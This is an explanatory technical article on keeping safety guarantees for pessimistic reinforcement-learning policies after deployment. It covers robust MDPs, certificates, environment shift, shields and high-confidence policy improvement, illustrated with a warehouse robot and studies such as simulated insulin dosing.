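# Safe online adaptation of pessimistic policies after deployment

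## What is a pessimistic policy, and what can be certified about it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. A pessimistic policy is trained to do well even if the parts of the world its designers know least about turn out badly. That caution sometimes lets the designers give the policy a certificate, which is a proved or statistically supported statement that it meets a safety requirement under stated assumptions. Safe online adaptation is the problem of changing the policy after deployment, when the world changes or turns out to differ from the training data, without losing the assurance that justified deploying it.

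The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For a robot that carries goods across a warehouse, the state is its position, load and battery level, and the actions are the moves open to it. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. Rewards add points for a delivery and subtract them for delay. The robot's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one received now. Chance affects every run, so researchers compare policies by their expected return. A critic is a learned function that estimates the expected return for a given state and action, and training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates.

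Now suppose the robot cannot practise, and its designers have only logs of earlier trips. Training on a fixed record like this is called offline reinforcement learning. It already has warehouse uses, though the nearest example concerns people rather than robots. *Learning to Staff* (2026) describes staffing policies trained on historical decisions, the best of which raised throughput 2.4% above the human decisions when both ran in learned simulators. However, logs never cover everything. The critic can only extrapolate for actions that hardly appear in them, and training then favours the highest estimates, which are often the most mistaken.

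### Two ways to be pessimistic

A toy example with invented numbers shows both remedies. At one junction the robot can take the main aisle or a shortcut, and the trip ends there, so discounting doesn't matter. The logs contain 1,000 trips down the main aisle and only 10 through the shortcut. Each route was clear on 90% of its trips.

| | Main aisle | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if clear / if blocked | 9 / −1 | 12 / −8 |
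| Average reward r | 8 | 10 |
| Uncertainty u | 0.043 | 0.43 |
| Penalised reward, r − 20u | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Worst case over the interval | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Here u is the margin of error on the chance of a clear route. For N trips and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives u = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2N)).

The common remedy in offline reinforcement learning is to penalize uncertainty. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) fits a model of the environment to the logs, then replaces each reward r with r − λu, where u is the model's estimated uncertainty and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the robot takes the shortcut, because its average is 10 and the main aisle's is 8. Once λ exceeds about 5.2, the robot takes the main aisle, although nothing in the logs shows that the shortcut is bad.

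With a suitable penalty, the policy's return in the fitted model is provably a lower bound on its true return. Without the penalty, the two returns differ by a sum of errors, one for each step, in the predicted value of the next state. The penalty corrects for this by subtracting an upper bound on each error. The proof requires that u bound the model's error for every state and action, and that λ be large enough to convert an error in probabilities into an error in value. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used a looser estimate for u, the largest standard deviation predicted by any of several neural networks, and tuned λ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so a policy trained this way is cautious but has no certified lower bound on its true return.

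Robust MDPs reach pessimism by a different route. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets it out, the designer collects every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data into an uncertainty set 𝒫, and then solves

max over policies π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ),

where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in environment P. One can read this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the worst environment in the set. In the warehouse, the chance of a clear route lies between 0.86 and 0.94 for the main aisle and between 0.47 and 1 for the shortcut, which gives the worst cases in the table's last row. If the logs had held 1,000 shortcut trips with the same 90% success, the shortcut's worst case would have been 9.1 and the robust policy would have taken it.

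The penalty and the worst case are closely related. With λ = 20, the full gap between the shortcut's outcomes, the penalised value never exceeds the worst case over the interval. The penalty is cruder because it uses the same λ for both routes, which lowers the main aisle's value more than is warranted.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) derive worst-case guarantees from logs in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They put an interval like the ones above around every transition probability, widened so that all the intervals contain the true probabilities at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Anything they prove for every environment consistent with these intervals then holds, with that same probability, for the environment that produced the logs. The intervals describe uncertainty about one fixed warehouse at the time of logging, and they don't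 account for later changes to its layout unless someone widens them for that purpose.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers in this field use the word "safe" for properties that have rather little to do with one another.

In work on *safe policy improvement*, "safe" means no worse than a baseline policy, the one already in use. The new policy's expected return must be at least the baseline's minus a tolerance ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. Galesloot and colleagues point out that the baseline is itself only assumed to be safe. If a robot clips a shelf once a day under the old policy, it may do the same under the new one, or even clip shelves more often if faster deliveries make up for the lost reward.

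Another tradition measures harm separately from reward. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost within a limit d. This constrains only the average. Nine trips with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 200 average 20, so they satisfy a limit of 20. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that its guarantee has this form and does not bound every individual run. Because a limit on the average allows such high-cost runs, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) abandons expected cost and requires the constraint to hold at every step.

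Most people outside the field would probably take safety to mean that stricter requirement, that the robot never takes a forbidden action or enters a forbidden state. A deterministic certificate for this is sometimes possible. A shield, for example, is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites shields that engineers derive from logical specifications and that give hard guarantees. This requires a trustworthy model of whatever matters for safety. When outcomes are random, the usual substitute is to require that the system stay inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a well-chosen cost constraint can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it.

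A certificate often involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and of sampling models, the expected cost stays within the limit for every policy they run. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high confidence, the chance of breaking a safety rule stays below a threshold. Suppose a certificate guarantees with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs end in a violation. The 1% applies to each run separately, while the 5% is the risk, taken once when the designers built the uncertainty set, that the set does not contain the true environment. If it does not, the 1% limit is no longer guaranteed for any run or any robot in the fleet, and averaging over more runs does not help.

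All of these certificates depend on assumptions. Vignola and colleagues observe that nobody can certify any policy as safe without a structural assumption about the dynamics.

### What one recent certificate covers

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, present a method for cases where nobody can write down a trustworthy cost function but people can still judge which of two short clips looks safer. From such comparisons they train a score for states, average it over each recorded trajectory, and keep the trajectories above a threshold. To set the threshold, they draw 200 trajectories at random and label each by whether it exceeded its cost budget. They then test thresholds from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure. They train the policy by behaviour cloning, which means imitating the recorded actions in the trajectories they kept. If the strictest threshold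 fails, the method issues no certificate and trains on a conservative selection that it reports as uncertified.

With the main settings, the procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance, over the random draw of the 200, of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the trajectories are unsafe. The certificate covers only that finite set of recorded trajectories, not a policy or the environment where they were recorded. The 10% limit also does not mean that a given certificate is 90% likely to be right. On one task, Ant, fewer than 1% of repeated draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

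The experiments showed a gap between the data and the policies cloned from it. Across fifteen simulated tasks, the cloned policies stayed within their cost budget on twelve, but the certificate was issued on only four. On Swimmer, which was not one of the four, just 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below the 25% ceiling, yet the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

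Haroon and Fleming therefore certify the finished policies separately, by running them and counting the outcomes. A statistical bound on expected cost certified ten of the fifteen tasks in every repetition. That certificate does cover a policy, but only the exact one they ran, in the simulator as it was during those runs.

Galesloot and colleagues certify the policy without running it, but this requires stronger assumptions. The designer must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action their policy takes leaves some way to continue that keeps the chance of failure within a threshold. Risks already taken do not count toward that threshold, so the total risk over a long run can exceed it.

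### Policy shift and environment shift

Every certificate for a policy therefore concerns a pair: one policy, and one environment or set of environments. Either half can move.

*Policy shift* is the change in behaviour that an update causes, such as the robot taking the shortcut on 30% of trips instead of 1%. The designer chose this change and can measure it before the robot moves by comparing the old and new action probabilities in any state.

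*Environment shift* is a change in the transitions, the rewards or the incoming situations after the certificate was issued, such as a new forklift route that blocks the main aisle every afternoon. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists smaller examples from robotics, including worn gripping pads, a slipped camera mount and an actuator that runs hotter than it used to. Nobody chose these changes, and the designer can only infer them from what happens. Not all of them call for a new policy. A loose camera needs tightening, and the survey warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

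The two kinds of shift can look alike in the data. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) describes the easy case, in which the policy and the transitions are both deterministic. If the agent starts to visit new states while its policy stays the same, the transitions have probably changed. This inference requires an unchanged policy, because a robot that has just been retrained can visit new places in a warehouse where nothing has moved.

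Sometimes the policy shift causes the environment shift. A *reactive environment* changes in response to the policy deployed in it. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed systems should keep learning, gives the example of markets that respond to automated trading strategies. In the warehouse, staff who notice that the robot now usually takes the shortcut may start leaving pallets in the main aisle.

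### Why anyone would update a certified policy

Often nobody should update the deployed policy. Even *Position* accepts that a fixed policy suffices when the environment stays within what the agent can represent and handle. For the remaining cases, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for updating: the logs did not cover part of the environment, or the environment changed after logging.

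Unexplored regions are a particular problem for pessimistic policies, because a policy that avoids them doesn't collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty. The warehouse robot avoids the shortcut because it has no data on it, so after a million trips down the main aisle, its interval for the shortcut is as wide as on the first day. If the shortcut is actually clear 90% of the time, the robot gives up two points on every trip, indefinitely. Robot operators have started to address this problem. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet whose policy is first trained offline and then continually updated with the robots' own experience.

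Adapting the policy conflicts with keeping its guarantee. The certificate does not cover the new policy, and the evidence that might justify a new certificate has to come from actions that the old policy avoided because their worst case was too bad. If the environment has also changed, the original guarantee weakens even for an unchanged policy, by an amount that depends on how much the environment changed.

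A partial solution is to build the adaptation into the policy before certifying it, which is close to what Ni and colleagues want from offline training. A small example from Grand-Clément, adapted here to a warehouse, shows what this can gain. One of two aisles is permanently shut, and the designer does not know which. A robot that picks the open aisle earns one point and returns to choose again two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and has a worst-case return of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once and then remembers which aisle is open has a worst-case return of 4.29. This second policy adapts, but it is still a single fixed rule, so the worst-case guarantee covers its adaptation too.

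However, the guarantee assumes that the same aisle stays shut. If the open and shut aisles swap after the first trip, the robot that remembers always drives to the wrong one from then on, and its expected return drops to 0.45. The robot that tosses a coin still gets 2.37.

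## What does a certificate still guarantee after the environment changes?

How much of a certificate still holds after the environment changes depends mostly on whether the designers allowed for the new environment. The robot that remembered which aisle was open lost its guarantee when the aisles swapped because its designers had not planned for a swap.

### Inside the uncertainty set

The whole guarantee still holds if the new transition probabilities are in the uncertainty set. As *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains, a robust policy earns at least its certified worst case under any probabilities in that set. In the warehouse, the chance that the main aisle is clear was estimated from the logs to be between 0.86 and 0.94, which gave a worst case of 7.6 points per trip. If a busier forklift schedule lowers the true chance from 0.90 to 0.87, the average trip earns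 7.7 points and the certificate still holds. If the chance falls to 0.80, the certificate fails because the average is 7.0 points, below the certified worst case.

Nobody knows how much room the set leaves for change, because its width came from sampling error and the true chance could have been anywhere inside it. If the chance started at 0.87, a drop to 0.85 is already too much. More data narrows the set and leaves less room for change. After 100,000 trips, the interval would run only from about 0.896 to 0.904. The certified worst case would rise to nearly 8 points, but the same seemingly harmless drop to 0.87 would invalidate that guarantee. Designers can instead set the width from knowledge of the domain, an option in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), but a wider set lowers the guaranteed return.

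A certificate's guarantee can also depend on whether the environment keeps changing. In the standard robust problem, as Grand-Clément formulates it, the adversary picks transition probabilities from an allowed set and keeps them for ever. For a policy without memory, this restriction often makes no difference. If the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the choice of probabilities in one state doesn't limit the choice in others, an adversary facing a fixed memoryless policy has an ordinary MDP to solve, in which the aim is to minimise the return. Ordinary MDPs always have an optimal policy that ignores both the past and the date, so the adversary can do no more damage by changing the probabilities at every step. The certificate therefore still holds if the environment keeps changing within the set, which is why the coin-tossing robot kept its guarantee when the aisles swapped.

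Certificates based on test runs cover a distribution of conditions instead of a set. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a fixed policy on new tasks, provided they come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and leaves other distributions to future work. More testing can widen the coverage. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) add noise to a policy's sensor readings and actions at a grid of intensities, and map the region where its failure rate is acceptably low. But every point on the grid needs its own batch of runs, and the map covers only the kinds of disturbance the testers thought of.

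### Outside the set

Once the environment has left the set, the certified figure no longer applies. What remains is a perturbation bound, which limits how far the expected return can move given how far the environment has moved. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove one for environments that change between episodes, an episode being one complete run. From one episode to the next, the expected return of any fixed policy changes by at most

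γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest absolute value of any single reward, and ε_R is the largest change in the expected reward of any action in any state. For any state and action, the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states add up to at most ε_P. For example, moving 0.5% of the probability from one next state to another gives a sum of 0.01, because one probability falls by 0.005 and the other rises by the same amount.

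The second term bounds the loss from changed rewards. If the reward at each step falls by up to ε_R, the discounted total falls by up to ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1 − γ). The transition term is larger because the effects of changed transitions accumulate. The robot's distribution over positions can differ from the old one by ε_P after one step, 2ε_P after two steps, and tε_P after t steps. Each unit of difference lowers the expected reward at that step by at most R_max, so the total loss is at most R_max ε_P(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = R_max ε_P γ/(1 − γ)².

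Suppose R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.01 and ε_R = 0, a change most people would call small. At γ = 0.9, the bound allows the return to change by 0.9 per episode, and the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, it allows a change of 99, and the largest possible return is 100, so a policy that earned 100 in one episode might earn 1 in the next. After three such episodes, the bound allows a total change of 297, even though no two returns can differ by more than 200.

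Is the environment really that dangerous, or is the bound just loose? A bit of both. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the diverted probability grow without limit, until more than all of it has gone astray. They track the part of the two distributions that still overlaps, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε_P/2 per step and never falls below zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible change is then

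1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

| Rewards from 0 to 1, ε_P = 0.01, ε_R = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible return | 10 | 100 |
| Older bound | 0.45 | 49.5 |
| Bound of Lobel and Parr | 0.43 | 33.1 |

The older bound in the table is half the bound Chandak and colleagues give, because their rewards span twice the range. They call their bound tight, but their example uses γ = 0, where the transition term is zero.

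The bound of 33.1 can't be improved without further assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it. A robot stays in one state and earns one point per step. After the change, each step carries a 0.5% chance of moving it to a second state, where it earns nothing and can't leave. Over a hundred steps, the chance of getting stuck is 39%, and the expected return drops from 100 to 67. The example is more worrying with costs in place of rewards, because a policy with an expected cost of zero can end up with an expected cost of 33, far above a limit of, say, 20. Slow drift can eventually have the same effect, since ten successive changes of 0.01 in the same direction make ε_P = 0.1 and raise the possible loss to 83 out of 100.

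These are worst cases, and most changes don't create traps. Chandak and colleagues consider the bound too large to be useful. They instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which they extrapolate to test new policies. This assumption suits a motor whose friction slowly increases but, as they acknowledge, fails when a robot suffers physical damage or gets new sensors. If the environment can change arbitrarily, past data can't support any guarantee about the next episode.

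### Eight safe-learning algorithms meet new patients

Experiments are needed to measure how much policies lose under ordinary variation. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran a detailed experiment on simulated people with diabetes. A policy recommends insulin doses and meals every five minutes. The simulator covers three conditions (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one) and three age groups. For each combination of condition and age group, they trained policies with eight algorithms that maximise reward while trying to keep the expected cost under a limit.

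Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient, then ran it without further training on other patients for seven simulated days. Patients differ in how quickly they absorb food and how strongly they respond to insulin, and the policy observes neither directly. A new patient is therefore an environment shift, although nothing has changed over time.

Success meant keeping blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) more than 80% of the time, and keeping a clinical risk index below 5. The index weighs low glucose more heavily than high glucose, because low glucose is more immediately dangerous.

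Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average on their training patients, but none did on unseen patients. For those seven, time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, and the risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, reached only 37% time in range on its training patients, so its problem was the training itself.

Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one patient to reflect the scarcity of patient data, and policies trained on a varied group might well lose less. The result still counts against treating a satisfied constraint as a property of the policy, because these seven would have looked acceptable in any test on the patients they had trained with.

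Kwon and colleagues then added a runtime filter, which they call a predictive shield, without changing the underlying policy. The shield forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for a few candidate actions and makes the dangerous ones much less likely to be chosen. Their main results give an average for each of the eight algorithms in each of the three conditions, or 24 averages in total. The shield raised the number that met both targets from 2 to 14. The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose from 79% to 93% for PPO-Lag and from 82% to 95% for CPO. Time in range improved in 22 of the 24 cases and fell by about 0.2 percentage points or less in the other two.

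The shield could not make up for a bad policy. Even with it, PCPO kept glucose in range less than 46% of the time in every condition. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the shield slightly increased time in range for three algorithms but made glucose more variable, probably because it makes patients eat when their glucose gets too low. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often did harm. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, it reduced low-glucose events, but high-glucose events rose from 2% to 14% and time in range fell from 79% to 73%. Forecasting made evaluation runs with the predictive shield 33 to 41 times slower, which matters less when decisions are five minutes apart.

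The predictive shield's own guarantee also depends on the environment. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than a margin ε, then any action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. Kwon and colleagues used a margin of 10 mg/dL. In a separate test on unseen patients, however, the forecaster's average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes to about 30 in children with type 1, so the assumption looks doubtful for those children. The shield also penalises risky actions instead of forbidding them, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they ran. The evidence for its benefits comes from simulation experiments, on shifts that the forecaster can partly infer from recent readings.

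### Leaving the policy alone is also a risk

Keeping the certified policy until someone proves an update safe removes the risk from policy shift but does nothing about environment shift, even though it seems to be the cautious response to a change.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an example from outside the field of control, a system that answers the requests it is confident about and declines the rest. Its guarantees cover only the distribution of requests used for certification. When 30% of requests fit none of its categories, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75.3% under its original rule for when to answer. Adjusting the rule to the new mix raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. In a harder case, the correct answers themselves had changed, and recalibrating at the higher of two levels of change led the system to decline every request.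 A classifier can do that at little risk, but a robot halfway down an aisle or a system dosing a patient's insulin may have no harmless way to decline.

Suppose tests once showed that the warehouse robot collided on fewer than 1% of its trips down the main aisle, but a new forklift route has since raised the rate to 4%. The untested shortcut would now lead to a collision on 0.5% of trips. The operator knows neither current rate, and under company policy an untested route can replace a certified one only after tests show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%.

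GS and colleagues use this kind of rule to accept or reject policies whose inner workings they cannot see. They run N independent trials, count the failures, and use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper confidence limit for the true failure rate. The policy passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. A route that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^N chance of completing N trials without a failure. That chance first drops below 5% at N = 299, so the shortcut needs 299 trips in a row without a collision.

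Over 299 trips, the main aisle causes about 12 collisions and the shortcut about 1.5. Yet the shortcut passes the test only 22% of the time, since 0.995^299 is about 0.22. In the other 78% of cases, the rule sends the robot back to the main aisle, which is eight times as dangerous. The test is working as intended, because it protects against approving a bad route by rejecting most good ones when the sample is small.

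A longer test can allow some failures. With 1,049 trips, the operator can accept up to five collisions and still have 95% confidence, and the shortcut's chance of passing rises to about 57%. If the robot keeps to the main aisle while someone tests the shortcut separately, it will have about 42 collisions over those 1,049 trips. Testing the shortcut on live deliveries would result in about five, but the robot would be using the route before the operator had the proof that the company's rule requires.

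Stricter targets require more trips. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trips without a failure, and below 0.01% it takes almost 30,000. The binomial calculation also requires independent trials under the same conditions. GS and colleagues arrange this by resetting a simulator before every run, which isn't possible in a working warehouse. At 50 trips a day, 299 trips take six days. If the forklift route changes again on the fourth day, the results will combine trips under the new route with trips under conditions that no longer apply.

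Evidence against the main aisle arrives sooner, and the robot collects it on its normal trips. At a collision rate of 4%, the operator can expect four collisions in the next 100 trips. If the rate were still 1%, the chance of four or more would be less than 2%. The operator may therefore have good reason to distrust the main aisle long before having good reason to trust the shortcut. The company's rule doesn't account for this. It requires a fixed standard of proof for the shortcut but lets the robot keep using the main aisle under a certificate issued before the warehouse changed.

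This does not mean that the operator should switch, because the example assumes a low failure rate for the shortcut, and in practice nobody knows that rate. Suppose the operator thinks the shortcut fails either 0.5% or 20% of the time. Compared with the main aisle at 4%, switching then reduces the expected number of collisions only if the operator is more than 82% sure of the lower figure.

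## How can a new policy be tested before it replaces the deployed one?

In the warehouse, the operator learned about the shortcut by sending the robot down it. The deployed policy's logs can provide evidence without a new trial. If that policy takes the shortcut on even 1% of trips, its logs contain some information about a policy that would take it more often. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform, so a designer can reject a bad update before any robot runs it.

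Methods for *safe policy improvement* often use such estimates as a gate:

1. Run the baseline policy and log the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability the baseline gave to each action it took.
2. Split the logs into two parts.
3. Search one part for a promising candidate policy.
4. Use the other part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
5. Replace the baseline only if that bound reaches the required level. Otherwise keep the baseline and collect more data.

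### Reweighting old trips

The standard tool for step 4 is importance sampling. Write τ for a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. Its probability under a policy π is

P(τ | π) = P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …

The candidate's expected return is the sum of P(τ | π) R(τ) over all trajectories, where R(τ) is the return. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(τ | π_b), the probability under the baseline, turns this sum into an average over the baseline's own trips, with each return multiplied by a weight P(τ | π) / P(τ | π_b). The transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. What remains is a product of likelihood ratios, one for each step:

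w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] · [π(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] · …

The designer knows both policies and can compute the importance weights without a model of the warehouse. But the transition probabilities cancel only if they are the same during logging and after deployment. Importance sampling therefore corrects for policy shift, not environment shift. If the forklift route has changed since the logs were made, the estimate is of how the new policy would have performed on the old route.

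The method also needs overlap between the two policies. If the baseline never takes the shortcut, there are no shortcut trips to reweight. Pessimistic policies are especially likely to have such gaps. Chandak and colleagues assume that the baseline gives every action some minimum probability. To keep this true, they reward randomness during the search for new policies.

Even with overlap, the weights can become very large. Suppose a trip has ten junctions. At each one, the baseline chooses at random, with equal probability, between the main aisle and a shortcut, while the candidate always takes the shortcut. A logged trip that took all ten shortcuts has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 at every step, so its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Every other trip has a weight of zero. Among 1,000 logged trips, there is a 38% chance that none took all ten shortcuts, which makes the estimated return zero. If exactly two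 did and each earned the maximum return of 1, the estimate is 2.05, about twice that maximum.

These errors average out slowly. Even if the candidate always earned exactly 1, the designer would need about 102,000 logged trips to bring the standard error down to 0.1. Small policy changes are much easier to test than large ones. If the candidate took each shortcut with probability 0.6 instead of 1, the designer would need only 48 trips.

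### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a complete procedure, based on importance sampling, for deciding whether to accept a new policy. The user picks a minimum performance level and an error rate δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that level is at most δ. If no candidate passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

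The main difficulty is getting a useful lower bound from such erratic weights. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the robot's two routes, gives a margin that grows with the largest possible value. With 1,000 trips and weights up to 1,024, the margin would be about 40, for a return that cannot exceed 1. Thomas and colleagues instead rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, then cap each weighted return at a chosen value. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true return.

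This bound is reliable but very cautious. In a test on synthetic data with occasional very large values, a nominal 95% bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials. Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximations that need less data, Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the logged returns to estimate how much their average varies. Neither is guaranteed to stay within the chosen error rate when the sample is finite. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the cautious bound produced an improvement from 900 trajectories, while the bootstrap could produce one from 50.

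When data were scarce, Thomas and colleagues also restricted the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action that had probability 0.4 under the initial policy must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. On Mountain Car, the restriction reduced the data that the cautious bound needed from 900 trajectories to 400.

Searching for a new policy and testing it require separate data because the search favours policies that look good in the logs by chance. If 20 bad candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it, so a policy that looked good by chance in the search has no advantage in the test.

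Repeating the procedure creates a similar problem. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. At 5% per update, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. To keep the bound at 5% over 20 updates, a designer would have to run each test at 0.25%, which takes more data.

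For practical use, Thomas and colleagues recommend a version that reuses old test data, which breaks the strict separation but makes each test more powerful. With an allowed error rate of 5%, its measured error rate was zero on a grid task and on a marketing task built from a large company's data, and below 0.6% on Mountain Car. None of these environments changed during the experiments.

Testing only a new policy's return does not limit collisions. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies high-confidence tests to safety requirements, each with its own cost and limit. The cost is 1 when the system breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, so users only need a way to detect violations.

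### Comparing two policies in the same environment

A designer who has a model can compare the policies across an uncertainty set instead of using importance weights. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows why it is too strict to require that the new policy's worst case beat the baseline's best case. Suppose both policies end at the same loading bay, which is worth either 10 or −10 points, and the new policy earns one extra point on the way. The new policy is one point better whatever the bay is worth, but it fails the test because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10. The baseline would also fail if compared with itself, because its worst case is −10.

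Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the policies within each environment and look for the policy that solves

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of [R(π, P) − R(π_b, P)] ).

In the loading-bay example the difference is always 1, so the new policy passes. The solution is at least as good as the baseline everywhere in the uncertainty set, because keeping the baseline would give a difference of zero.

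Sometimes the best solution is a random mixture. If one change gains a point only in environment A and another gains a point only in environment B, neither change alone guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them by a coin toss gains half a point on average in either environment.

The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. Petrik and colleagues propose a shortcut that treats the baseline's transition probabilities as known exactly, on the grounds that the baseline usually collected the data. In simulated customer-interaction and energy-trading problems, this did better than the standard methods in most cases, especially with little data. But the original guarantee no longer holds if the baseline's transitions are also uncertain. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*,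 point out that when the baseline tries every action, the assumption removes all the uncertainty and reduces the method to ordinary, incautious reinforcement learning.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, is simpler. The designer picks a threshold N and counts how often each state-action pair appears in the logs. For any pair that appears fewer than N times, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the action with the highest estimated value among those logged there at least N times.

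The robot's original logs held 1,000 trips down the main aisle and 10 through the shortcut, so the baseline takes the shortcut about 1% of the time. The table shows how often the new policy takes it when N = 20 and the main aisle averages 8 points. The relaxed version can also lower the probability of a rarely seen action, but it can't raise it.

| Shortcut trips in the logs | Shortcut's average reward | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
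|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 6 | 1% | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

With only two actions, SPIBB leaves the policy unchanged if one of them is rare. Ten more trips can then raise the probability of taking the shortcut from 1% to 100%. The relaxed version has no safety guarantee, but Laroche and colleagues found that it usually performed better and was even safer in their experiments. Over repeated updates, though, it can stop the robot from taking the shortcut at all, whereas SPIBB keeps the occasional visits. The robot then collects no more data there, so an unlucky start can rule out a good route for ever.

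The SPIBB guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at least the baseline's minus ζ, where

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − G.

V_max is the largest possible absolute return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that a model fitted to the logs predicts. A real improvement is guaranteed only if G exceeds the first term, which allows for estimation error.

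That term is usually huge. Laroche and colleagues used a small grid with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows for an error of about 128, while the maximum return is 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every state-action pair the policy can change. The experiments used far lower thresholds, typically 5 to 20, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe at those settings comes from their results, not the theorem.

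The experiments are fairly convincing. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each with every method, and averaged the worst 1% of outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, because it relied on actions that the logs contained only once or twice. With N = 20, SPIBB was safe and came close to the best possible policy on large datasets. Worst-case optimisation did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. Avoiding uncertainty, as a pessimistic policy does, can therefore be worse than continuing to do what already works.

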